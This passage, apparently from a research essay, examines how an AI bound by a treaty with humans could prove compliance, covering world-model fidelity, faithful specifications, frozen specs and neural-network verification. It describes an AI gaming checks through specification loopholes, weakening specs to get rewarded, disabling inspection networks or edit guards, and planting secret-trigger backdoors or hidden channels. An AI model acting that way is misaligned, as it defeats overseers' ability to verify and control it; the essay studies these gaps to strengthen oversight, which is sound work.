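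1. Fidelity: *a* ≤ *g* at every moment.
2. Contract: *g* ≤ 10,000 at every moment.
3. Adequacy: if *a* ≤ *g* and *g* ≤ 10,000, then *a* ≤ 10,000.

A kernel can check a proof of line 2, and line 3 is simple arithmetic. Line 1 is about data centres and the people who rent them out. If the AI already had 500 chips when the allocator began counting from 0, line 1 would be false from the start, and the AI could reach 10,500 chips even with a valid proof of line 2.

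Fidelity also depends on what the records state. "The hotel confirmed the booking at three o'clock" is still true if the hotel cancels at four, but "the room is booked" is not. The parties can make a term easier to prove by having it refer to dated events, as the first statement does. However, a proof that the hotel confirmed the booking at three doesn't guarantee that the family will have a room at four.

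A bad world model can make a proof too easy. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, the agent has to prove that an action keeps the contract in every outcome the model allows. If the model mistakenly allowed no outcomes, this would be trivially true, and the agent could get approval for any action. The design therefore also requires a proof that the model allows at least one outcome. This doesn't help if the model allows some outcomes but omits the one that actually happens.

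The world model must cover more for the terms further down the table. For the stop command, it must include the longest time that each instruction can take and how the command travels from the human's button to the processor. For deletion, the AI could prove that its program overwrites every device on a list and then halts. But the treaty requires the deletion of *all* copies, and no analysis of the program can show that the list is complete, since somebody may hold an undeclared copy.

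### Where the words have no agreed formal meaning

Deletion is also hard to define. An exact duplicate of the AI's weights is clearly a copy, and so, presumably, is an encrypted or compressed one. But the AI could train a different network to behave just as it does. If such a network counts as a copy, Rice's theorem rules out any general test for copies. The parties could agree that only the original weights count, but then the AI could satisfy the term and still survive in another form.

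"Truthful" has at least three meanings. The easiest to prove is that the AI reports exactly what its sensors recorded, which is a statement about the program. A more useful one is that its reports are true. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with an example from earlier research. A camera watches a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the picture stays the same, so a correct report of the picture would suggest that the diamond was still there. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) warns that a verified computation with wrong inputs "can certify a wrong conclusion with mathematical precision."

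The third meaning is that the AI reports what it believes. We would then not need a model of the vault, but we would need a reliable way to find out what the AI believes, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider difficult for a black-box model.

Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss harm, which is hard to define because people disagree about borderline cases and because a definition of harm needs a definition of causation. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of both, but Dalrymple and colleagues admit that neither is easy to formalize in general. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on almost any fact about the person who receives it.

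One response is to replace harm in the treaty with something measurable that usually accompanies it. This becomes less reliable as the AI gets better at planning, because of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. An AI whose treaty counts only hospital admissions as harm could comply by keeping injured people out of hospital.

Sometimes a whole system is easier to specify than one of its parts. Nobody can write down exactly which images show a pedestrian, but engineers can state that a car must never touch a pedestrian. They can do this because contact between two bodies happens at a definite place and time. The effects of a superintelligence on an economy are not so clearly bounded.

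Autonomy is even harder to state precisely. The sketch in the table compares the choice a person makes with the choice she would have made without the AI's influence. But a doctor's honest advice also influences her choice, and it should. Forbidding only manipulation would require a formal definition of manipulation. Forbidding the AI to remove any option a person has would rule out inventing a vaccine, since that removes the option of living in a world without it. A more precise world model won't settle these questions, because the parties disagree about what they want.

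### Rules that people have already formalized

In 2026 several groups formalized rules that AI systems could prove they had followed. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes *proof-carrying output*, in which an AI sends a proof with each answer instead of with its program. An authority publishes a rule *φ* that a computer can evaluate, and an answer *y* to an input *x* complies if *φ*(*x*, *y*) = 1. Before acting on the answer, the user checks the proof with independent software. The user then records a cryptographic commitment to the answer, the proof and the time in a ledger that nobody can alter, so that auditors can later confirm what the user relied on.

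Avni and colleagues implemented three case studies on calculating tax, checking that an autonomous vehicle complies with its rules, and making recommendations transparent. They used the proof assistant Rocq for some of the work. For rules about quantities that change over time, they used signal temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "for the next ten seconds, the distance to the car in front is at least five metres".

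The method covers only rules that refer to finite ranges of things and finite stretches of time. It doesn't cover free prose, or establish whether the inputs are genuine or the specification is right. It suits the first two rows of the table, at least for one action at a time. It can't express the protected-file term, because that term compares two runs and *φ* covers only a single input and output. It can express truthful reporting only if "true" means "follows from the signed documents", and it can't express harm or autonomy at all.

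*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a cryptographic certificate for each action an AI takes. Humans could check that the action complies with a policy without seeing the private data behind it, which might make an AI more willing to accept inspection. But somebody has to write the policy as an exact condition first.

Tax is the best documented of these areas. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had language models translate 26 American tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of Lean. Each cell of a form became a small function, such as the one that limits the deduction for state and local taxes in 2025. For most taxpayers the limit is $40,000, minus 30 per cent of any income above $500,000, but never less than $10,000. Someone with an income of $550,000 can deduct at most $40,000 − $15,000 = $25,000.

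Han and colleagues ran the functions on tax returns that people had already worked out, found the cells with wrong answers, and had the model rewrite the functions for those cells until every cell matched. They then tested the finished program on 51 returns written by accountants, which the model had never seen. With GPT-6 as the translator, the program got all 51 right. With the six other translators they tried, it scored between 0 and 95 per cent. The best model that filled in returns directly from the instructions, with web access, got 66 per cent.

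Han and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score on 51 returns doesn't show that the program agrees with the law for every taxpayer. For example, the limit on deducting state and local taxes depends on *modified* adjusted gross income, which adds back certain income from abroad. According to a comment in the code, the program uses ordinary adjusted gross income as an approximation. Anyone with enough foreign income could get the wrong limit, and no test would reveal this unless it included such a person. A proof that an AI had calculated someone's tax correctly according to this program would contain the same mistake.

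Tax forms were also an unusually good place to start. Han and colleagues chose them over the underlying statutes because the forms give ordinary taxpayers concrete steps that need little legal interpretation. Officials had already done most of the work of turning the law into arithmetic, but no one has done this for serious harm.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

The most detailed case for attempting the harder terms anyway comes from Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro. They call an AI *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a specification and a verifier. The verifier has to show that the AI satisfies the specification in the world the model describes.

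They grade each of the three components by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The world model has grades from 0 to 5, the specification from 0 to 7 and the verifier from 0 to 10. A few of the grades show the range:

| | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 0: none | 0: no quantitative guarantee |
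| Intermediate | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize | 8: a search for failures, with a known limit on how much it has left uncovered |
| High | 4: models proved to agree with the laws of physics | 6: hand-written rules for broad properties that take great effort to formalize | 9: a reliable upper bound on the probability of failure, which a formal proof can reduce to zero |
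| Highest | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier of grade 8 or above. A machine-checked proof that nobody can read has grade 9, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider sufficient.

The three grades are largely independent, which helps explain why the terms in the table differ so much. A proof that the allocator's record never goes above 10,000 has a grade 9 verifier but only a grade 3 specification. Its world model comes close to grade 5, because the proof holds wherever the processor works as described. To prove that the AI causes no serious harm, we would need a specification of grade 6 or 7 and a world model that covers people. A better verifier couldn't make up for lacking either.

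A guarantee in this sense can be a proof, a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computation. Allowing all three makes the programme easier to carry out, but a treaty partner would have to check which kind it was getting. Certifying that the chance of a breach is below one per cent a year is much weaker than certifying that a breach is impossible.

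When the paper came out, Dalrymple was leading a programme to put these ideas into practice at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original aim, in its 2024 thesis, was to show that frontier AI could be economically useful in business and in safety-critical areas. By April 2025 the programme had £59 million. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were to work on applications, including one to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid.

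In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would stop investing in specialized AI systems to use its tools and would expand the tools themselves. The programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, now describes a broad mathematical toolkit that the programme will try out on cybersecurity. Dalrymple is now an adviser, and ARIA (2026) reported that he had handed over the directorship to Nora Ammann by the end of April 2026. In January, Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026) summarized an interview in which Dalrymple said that a complete guarantee of reliability might not come in time.

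ARIA says it still believes in the original vision and attributes the change to the speed of progress in frontier AI, so we shouldn't take the change as an admission that world models have failed. But it does move the programme towards the top of the table, since many cybersecurity specifications concern the software itself. Tegmark and Omohundro gave one example in 2023, that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and considered it quite easy to write formally.

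### The objections

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), the most detailed attack on the programme, begins with the point that proofs are about symbols and not about the world. In 2021, NASA landed a rover on Mars using software that its engineers had formally verified. The proofs ruled out failures caused by certain faults in the onboard program's own code, but they didn't guarantee that the rover would land, or even that its computer wouldn't short-circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes only a fifth of the risk to software. He knows of no physical system with the kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues want.

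This is correct, and it applies to every row of the table, since even the chip cap depends on fidelity. But it matters much more for some terms than for others. For the cap, humans have to confirm that the AI can get chips only through the allocator, which is a hard but finite job, and inspectors can do much of it by counting chips. For serious harm, they would have to confirm an assumption about everything the AI could affect.

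Dickson next argues that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, he says, we would have to simulate its effects on a whole human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He adds that even with a perfect simulator, we wouldn't have the data to start it. Google's researchers spent years mapping one millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

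The problem of starting data affects simple terms too. For example, the AI held 500 chips before the allocator started counting, and the deletion term lacks an inventory of devices. But people can obtain a count of chips, unlike a complete description of a person.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complaint about complexity, and one of their replies is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step. If we have proved that the AI keeps a term for *n* steps according to the model, the probability that it really does so is at least (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*. This is a sensible way to account for an imperfect model, but the guarantee weakens quickly over a long treaty. With one step a day and *ε* = 0.001, the lower bound is 69 per cent after a year and less than 3 per cent after ten.

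A related idea is for the model to include everything people might do, instead of predicting what they will do, and for the proof to cover every case. This works well for proving that the AI wrote only to the listed recipients, because nothing they do with the messages changes whom it wrote to. Harm is much harder to handle this way, because if the model allows people to react in any way at all, somebody may hear an accurate weather forecast and drive into the storm. An AI could then satisfy the specification only by saying nothing. To prove more, we have to rule out some human reactions, which requires predicting what people will do.

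Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that good enough world models must be possible, because an AI that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well. That may be true, but the model would then be inside the AI, and the humans would have to read it or trust it. They asked for a proof because they could do neither with the AI's code. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it may be impossible for a model of human behaviour to be both accurate and understandable.

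Their last reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who would rely on testing instead. It helps the humans less in deciding whether to sign the treaty, because they can also choose terms that need fewer assumptions.

Dickson expects that advanced AI won't help much with any of this until it's too late, but there has been rapid progress on one part of the problem. In his 2025 talk, Tegmark reported that AI could write code together with a proof that it met a given specification in 82 per cent of cases in Dafny, a language designed for verified programming. The figure was 44 per cent for Rust and 27 per cent for Lean. But these tasks begin with a specification and concern only the program, so the results are little evidence of whether AI can produce a definition of harm or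 a model of the human body that we would have reason to trust.

Another worry is that little of what people want from an AI can be formally verified. No formula defines a correct business plan or medical opinion. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* partly addresses this with a method for training models to prove each answer correct to a verification algorithm that no model can fool into accepting a wrong answer. The method requires a verification algorithm for the question, so it extends verification to more mathematical problems but not to business plans.

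For most treaty terms, humans don't need to verify the AI's answers. The chip cap applies whether or not the AI's business plan is good, and the list of recipients applies regardless of the quality of its messages. Difficulty verifying answers is a much more serious problem for truthful reporting, because that term requires the answers themselves to be true.

Some of the disagreement comes from the breadth of the original claims. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that anyone who wants to be sure an AI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" should require a proof of it. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification but that many papers substantially overclaim. In a comment published with Dickson's essay, however, a reader complains that Dickson attacks a straw man. Dalrymple and colleagues propose proving arbitrary DNA harmless,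 but they also suggest more modest projects, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens.

The synthesizer shows how a term can move up the table. "Make nothing harmful" requires a model of the human body, while "make nothing on this list" requires little more than comparing strings of letters. An engineer could probably prove the second today for a simple machine, if its hardware does what its program tells it. But an AI that wanted to cause harm would then look for a pathogen that isn't on the list.

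## Writing the specification, and deciding who writes it

Somebody has to write the list of pathogens that the synthesizer must not make, and the proof will pass the checker whether or not the list is complete. The checker isn't given the treaty, so it can't check whether the specification matches what the parties agreed. In an example from *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

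A specification is *faithful* if it permits exactly what the ordinary-language wording permits. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) defines this with sets. Let *R* be the set of input-output pairs that the wording allows, and *F* the set that the formal version allows. The specification is *sound* if *F* ⊆ *R* and *complete* if *R* ⊆ *F*. An unsound specification can let a bad program pass, and an incomplete one can make a good program fail.

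Their example is a program that finds the first place where a number occurs in a sorted list, or answers −1 if the number isn't there. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, counting from 0, the first 20 is at position 1. A specification that only requires a 20 at the reported position would also accept the answer 3. One that doesn't allow −1 as an answer would reject the right answer whenever the number is missing.

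A careless assumption about the inputs can also hurt the humans. If the specification covers only lists in which no number repeats, a verified program may do anything with the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A phrase such as "while the inspection network is working" could leave a similar gap in a treaty. The proof would guarantee nothing about the AI's conduct when the network is down, and the AI might be able to disable the network.

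### Human experts

Human experts have traditionally written specifications. An expert could plant a loophole, perhaps because the AI had bribed or persuaded them, and their colleagues would have to notice it when reading or testing the specification. Honest mistakes in specifications are much better documented than deliberate loopholes.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for faults in three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps data consistent across several computers. Of the 16 faults they found, 11 were in the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. They found none in the verified protocols, although they looked specifically for protocol faults, which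 are common in mature unverified systems.

One specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so the system could repeat a request after receiving a duplicated network packet and still meet the specification. The connecting code failed in similar ways. In one system, it made a very small world-model error by assuming that a single read from the network would return a whole request, and the server crashed when only part of one had arrived.

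Three research prototypes are a small sample, but later studies found similar results. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), none of the known faults in CompCert, a C compiler, was in its verified parts. Most were in the last stage, which prints the assembly instructions. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found errors in specifications that programmers had written as ordinary code, and some of these errors had remained for years. A simplified stand-in for a function had hidden one of the errors.

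A formal reference can also be wrong while the program is right. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reported this in 2026 about Libcrux, a cryptographic library from CE Labs. The reference described ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys. One step of the standard multiplies a number *y* by 3,329, divides by 2*ᵈ* and rounds to the nearest whole number. Computers usually round down when they divide whole numbers, so the programmer first adds half the divisor, 2*ᵈ*⁻¹. The reference added 1,664, which is right for the reverse step, where the divisor is 3,329. With *d* = 4, the results are:

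| *y* | Correct calculation | Calculation in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0 + 8) ÷ 16, which rounds down to 0 | (0 + 1,664) ÷ 16 = 104 |
| 1 | (3,329 + 8) ÷ 16, which rounds down to 208 | (3,329 + 1,664) ÷ 16, which rounds down to 312 |

The reference also added two polynomials in different representations without first converting one of them. Symbolic Software slightly overstates the rounding error by claiming that the reference gives a wrong answer on every input for every *d* in the standard. With *d* = 11 and *y* = 0, the reference correctly returns 0.

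The proof that the program matched this reference should have failed, but CE Labs' build settings accepted it without checking it, so the mismatch went unnoticed. The default settings also let through a false lemma that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in a single bit. CE Labs' documentation listed both parts as verified.

The two companies were already quarrelling over earlier vulnerability reports, so Symbolic Software is not neutral, though anyone can repeat the arithmetic. CE Labs replied to those earlier reports on 12 February, writing that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far and attributing two of the reported faults to unverified parts. It said it would be very interested in any fault that verification should have caught. Symbolic Software published the errors in the reference later, so the reply doesn't cover them.

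In Libcrux, the programmers had followed the published standard, so a completed proof attempt would have exposed the wrong reference. The humans in the treaty can't count on a proof attempt to expose a faulty specification, because if the AI writes its program to fit that specification, the two will match and the proof will be valid.

### An AI drafts and humans approve

An AI could draft specifications much faster than experts, and humans would only have to approve them. Critics of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan argue that this leads to a regress, because people would have to trust the AI that turned "nobody can fly this plane into a building" into formal terms, or find some way to check its work. Another proof won't help, because no proof checker can compare a formula with an English sentence. If the superintelligence itself drafts the specification, it also has an interest in the result.

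Omohundro answers that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and that people already have many of them, such as the safety rules for biological laboratories. This stops the regress when humans can read and understand the whole specification, but not when the specification runs to thousands of pages, as a definition of harm might.

Even an AI that is not trying to deceive often gets specifications wrong. Agarwal and colleagues asked AI agents to write formal specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. They tested the specifications on the site's own test cases and on inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed every test on 77.8 per cent of the problems. Other frontier models did so on 51.1 to 57.8 per cent, and open-source models on at most 25.5 per cent. These scores are probably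 too high, because they fell as the researchers added tests. The agents often failed to specify problems that they could write a correct program to solve.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, came closer to the treaty case. They gave three language models a requirement and a program, without telling them whether the program was correct. For 903 faulty programs, a faithful specification would have made verification fail, but each model wrote one only about a quarter of the time. Depending on the model, between 33 and 83 of the faulty programs passed verification. In most of these cases the specification had copied the program's mistake, and in the rest it was too weak to expose it.

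These figures are rough. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which probably lowered the scores. They also classified the specifications with an automatic test that agreed only moderately with human judgement.

When the program was correct, the models produced a specification that the verifier could prove 22.7 per cent of the time if they were given only the program, and 18.5 per cent of the time if they were also given the requirement. In one case, the requirement was to count the cells in the *n*th diamond, with the diamond built up layer by layer. The program computed 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. A model given only the program wrote the same formula as the specification, and the verifier accepted it at once. A model also given the requirement wrote a specification that described the layers, and the verifier couldn't prove that the formula gave the same number.

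If an AI drafts a treaty specification, it should do so before anyone has written the program. A specification written afterward could simply describe what the program already does, and it would be easy to prove that the program meets it.

The humans then have to judge the draft. They can ask another AI for its opinion, but Agarwal and colleagues found that an AI judge missed 26 per cent of the failures that their tests caught. This may be partly because a reader who has just seen the words "sort a list" expects the formula to describe sorting. Amster and colleagues therefore had one model translate each specification back into English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model compare the translation with the requirement. One program was supposed to remove the first item of a list, but the translation of its specification described a list with all the items "except the last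 one", which revealed the mistake.

They tested this on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages. They scored each method by averaging the rates at which it accepted faithful statements and rejected unfaithful ones. A single model that saw both texts scored 80 to 84 per cent, and the blind translation raised this to between 88 and 93. When the translator could see the requirement, the rate of catching unfaithful statements fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. The benefit of the translation also depended on the judge. In a variant where the judge also saw the formal statement, the strongest judge did about as well without the translation, provided it had a list of harmless rewordings and common errors.

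The statements in this experiment were short, and most of the defects came from mechanical edits such as changing a number or negating a claim. A superintelligence could choose a loophole that an English translation of the formula wouldn't reveal. For example, "Chips granted never exceed 10,000" can be a fair translation of a formula even if the definition of "granted" contains a loophole.

Human review also has limits when there is a lot to read. According to Amster and colleagues, Sergiu Bursuc, Tegmark and others manually reviewed the specifications in their own 2025 benchmark for verified programming and found about a tenth too weak and a further sixth poorly translated from the original task. *Intent Formalization* (2026) suggests reducing the amount to read by replacing hundreds of specifications for a component's separate functions with one well-chosen invariant for the whole component.

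### Two teams, or a standing body

Two teams could each formalize the same treaty term without consulting each other, and then prove their versions equivalent. If *A*(*p*) means that program *p* meets the first version and *B*(*p*) that it meets the second, they have to prove that

for every program *p*, *A*(*p*) if and only if *B*(*p*).

They couldn't simply compare the texts. Amster and colleagues found that when people separately formalized the same competition problems in Lean and Isabelle, the two statements contained different numbers of numerals in 63 per cent of the pairs.

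A failed proof can reveal that two teams have specified different requirements. If one team's specification capped the allocator's counter and the other's capped the number of chips granted, the proof would fail for the second, because the original allocator meets only the first. The teams could then ask the parties which limit they meant.

To get a loophole past both teams, someone would have to put it in both versions. A traitor on one team couldn't do this. But whoever drafted the treaty could leave its wording ambiguous, and someone who supplied definitions to both teams could doctor them. A third team that started from the negotiators' records and wrote its own definitions might notice the problem.

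Honest teams can also make the same mistake. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, separately written versions of the same program failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain. This could be worse with AI teams. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) describes AI agents that review one another's work in separate sessions, but admits that this doesn't make their errors independent, since almost all run on the same model.

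As with a world model, the teams also need to prove that at least one situation satisfies their assumptions, or the equivalence could be trivially true.

A standing body could instead maintain reviewed templates for many treaties, such as "send messages only to recipients on list *L*", and let the parties fill in *L*. Outside experts would have years to study a template before a treaty relied on it, and the body could turn each fault they found into a permanent test. But the AI would have just as long to look for faults, and it could keep quiet about any it found. A flaw in a template would affect every treaty that used it, so the body's members would be targets for bribery. Publishing each change with its author and reasons would make a planted flaw easier to trace. Reviewers would still have to check each treaty, because a party could leave the template unchanged and put a loophole in *L*.

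Official standards contain honest mistakes too. Philipp reports a definition with a misplaced parenthesis in the standard for SMT-LIB, a common language for programs that solve logical and arithmetical problems. Another definition, read literally, gave different results from a leading solver on 12,867 inputs.

For common treaty terms, the best arrangement is probably a template that two teams have formalized separately. The AI that is party to the treaty shouldn't write any of the specification. Other AIs can help without being trusted if humans ask them to look for programs that satisfy a draft but break the treaty, since any such program shows that the draft is flawed, regardless of who found it.

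### Tests for a reviewer

Reviewers can run several tests without understanding the AI's program.

One way to check a specification is to prove consequences that should follow from it. In the ML-KEM step above, for example, an input of 0 should give 0. Anyone who had tried to prove this from the Libcrux reference would have found that it was false. For the term about messages, the reviewers could try to prove that an AI with an empty list writes to nobody.

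They can also check that deliberately broken programs fail verification. *MutDafny* (2025) does this for programs in the language Dafny. It makes a small change that mimics a common programming error, and if the program still passes, the specification may be too weak. The study used 118,458 pairs of original and altered programs.

Somebody has to examine the altered programs that pass verification, because not all of them reveal a weakness in the specification. In Philipp's experiments, verification rejected 396 of 492 altered programs. An AI agent examined the other 96 and judged that 10 behaved exactly like the originals. Another 32 erred only by rejecting things they should have accepted, and their specifications allowed this.

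Terms that a program can meet by doing nothing need a closer look. An AI that uses no chips should satisfy the chip cap, but one that refuses to register any questions shouldn't satisfy "answer every inspector's question." AlphaVerus, a system that learns to write verified code, checks each specification by trying to write a trivial program that meets it. Without such a check, Amster and colleagues explain, a model rewarded for verified code will learn to weaken the specification.

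A related fault is a condition that no run ever reaches, so it can never fail. *Verifying Verified Code* adapted an automatic search for such conditions and found errors with it. The more usual check, measuring how much of the code runs during testing, was not reliable enough.

The slowest test is to read every definition the specification uses, down to the formal language's built-in terms. A definition may not do what its name suggests. The faulty function in Libcrux was named "decompress", but it computed something else for about 18 months before Symbolic Software reported it.

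### Freezing the specification

Once the reviewers are satisfied with the specification, nobody should be able to change it to make a proof easier. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, built a system around this rule. AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all of its definitions, proofs and code. A human decides what to build and reviews the specifications, but nobody reads the generated code or proofs. The specifications are about 5,100 lines long, compared with roughly 132,000 lines of formal definitions, proofs and verified code.

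Before a specification is frozen, the human checks that it expresses what was intended, and reviewing agents look for counterexamples. The system then blocks the agents that write the program from editing it. If they find the specification unworkable, they can report the conflict and provide evidence, but they can't resolve it themselves.

Philipp used the system to build checkers for automated solvers, which search for a solution that satisfies a set of conditions. When a solver reports that no solution exists, there is no solution to inspect, so Philipp requires a proof that a verified checker accepts. The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers used to verify 20 pieces of software, three of which were the checkers themselves. Philipp or his agents wrote all 20, so the checkers may not certify every answer for other people's code. The checkers also accepted the proofs from 15,662 of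 15,693 runs of another solver.

Review caught mistakes that the agents' own tests had missed. One specification, which defined the meaning of a language that the verification software uses internally, failed four of its six reviews, even though the system's automatic validator had reported full success every time.

Freezing itself worked less well at first. Two of Philipp's three test attempts to edit a frozen specification succeeded, because the guard monitored the editing tools but not commands typed directly to the operating system. He closed this gap, but the guard runs under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could still deliberately disable it. Under a treaty, the humans can keep the approved specification on their own computer and check the proof against that copy.

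None of this makes the specification right. "A wrong specification can be frozen," Philipp writes, and he describes two backdoors that his own would allow. His frozen specification for one checker requires it to accept a proof only if the problem has no solution, but doesn't require it to accept every valid proof. A checker that rejected valid proofs when given a secret trigger would therefore satisfy the specification. A checker that copied its input to a hidden channel would also satisfy it. Philipp didn't build either backdoor, but the argument follows from the wording of the theorem. A proof about every input excludes only the backdoors that would violate the specification. To exclude the first backdoor, the humans would have to demand a second theorem, that the checker accepts every valid proof.

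### What "proved" meant for VIPER

The parties should also agree on what "proved" means. In the 1980s a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for systems in which a failure could kill people. Its promoters advertised a mathematical proof that the design met its specification. Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge, who had done much of the machine-checked work, had linked some of the more abstract descriptions of the chip, but nobody had completed a formal proof down to the circuits. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), she warned that a proof can only be about a model of a chip, not the physical chip.

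Charter Technologies, a company that had licensed VIPER, took legal action against the ministry in 1991 over the claims that VIPER had been proved correct. The designers had checked the lower levels of the design with less formal arguments and tests, so the dispute was partly about whether these counted as proof. Charter went out of business before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on it.

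Libcrux had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its documentation listed proofs as complete even though the default build didn't check them. Philipp's remedy is a trust manifest, a list of every step the system accepts without proof and every component it doesn't verify. A program compares the list with the code and reports any difference. A treaty could require the AI to attach such a list to each proof. The treaty could then define "proved" to mean that a named checker accepted a complete proof of a named specification, with no gaps except those on the list.

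### Gaps that appear after signing

Even with a faithful specification, a case will eventually come up that its writers didn't foresee. In a *New York Times* article about companies that use AI to verify software, Metz notes that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program. Economists use the term "incomplete contract" for an agreement that leaves some situations open.

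Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). In one of their examples, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and nobody has told it about a vase in the way. A human worker would walk round the vase even if her contract didn't mention it, because law and custom fill in what the contract leaves out, but the robot has only its reward to guide it.

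A kernel can't fill in unstated terms either. If somebody invented an optical processor that didn't count as a chip under the specification, the AI could use any number of them and its old proof would still be valid.

The treaty therefore has to name someone to settle such questions. If the AI decides what counts as a chip, the cap does little to limit it. If the humans decide alone, they could tighten the cap whenever they liked by calling more things chips, so the AI might not sign. A tribunal that both sides accept could rule on the new processor and order a change to the specification. The AI would then need a new proof, and perhaps a new program.

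The wording determines what happens in the meantime. Under "at most *N* chips", the AI may use optical processors until the tribunal acts. Under "only devices on the approved list, and at most *N* of them", it has to wait for approval. The second version is safer for the humans, but they could block a harmless device by never putting it to the tribunal. The AI would probably ask for a deadline after which a device counts as approved, but a superintelligence could submit new designs faster than any tribunal could examine them.

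## What to prove when the code is a neural network

Even with a sound specification, the AI has to prove that its own code meets it. The proof for the chip allocator could go through its six lines one by one, but a neural network's learned weights can't be read that way. Proof-carrying code was designed for programs that people write, and nobody has produced such a proof for a large network's behavior.

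The humans could still ask for a proof about the network itself, or have the AI replace the network with ordinary code. They could also leave the network unproved and demand a proof for each action, or settle for a cryptographic proof that the declared network produced a given output.

### Proving a property of the network

The usual way to prove something about a network is to start with the range of each input and work out, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible output. Suppose a small network decides how many chips to request, and the treaty limits each request to 12. The network has two inputs, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 10. It has two neurons, which replace any negative result with 0:

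*h*₁ = max(0, *x* − *y*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x* + *y* − 10)

request = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Both *x* − *y* and *x* + *y* − 10 lie between −10 and 10, so each neuron's output is at most 10 and the request is at most 20. This bound is correct but too high to prove the term, because it treats the neurons as independent, although *h*₁ can reach 10 only if *y* is 0 and *h*₂ only if *y* is 10.

A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. For any *z* between −10 and 10, max(0, *z*) is at most (*z* + 10)/2, which is a straight line. Using this line for both neurons gives

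*h*₁ + *h*₂ ≤ (*x* − *y* + 10)/2 + (*x* + *y*)/2 = *x* + 5 ≤ 15.

The two *y* terms cancel, which improves the bound, but 15 is still above 12. The last resort is to consider separately the cases in which each neuron is on or off:

| Case | Request | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| *x* ≥ *y* and *x* + *y* ≥ 10 | 2*x* − 10 | 10 |
| *x* ≥ *y* and *x* + *y* < 10 | *x* − *y* | 10 |
| *x* < *y* and *x* + *y* ≥ 10 | *x* + *y* − 10 | 10 |
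| *x* < *y* and *x* + *y* < 10 | 0 | 0 |

The request therefore never exceeds 10, and the network satisfies the term. But each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so a thousand neurons could need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases. Practical verifiers split a case only when the straight-line bounds are too loose.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools combine straight-line bounds with splitting and run on graphics processors. The field is growing. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), and 13 tools competed in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

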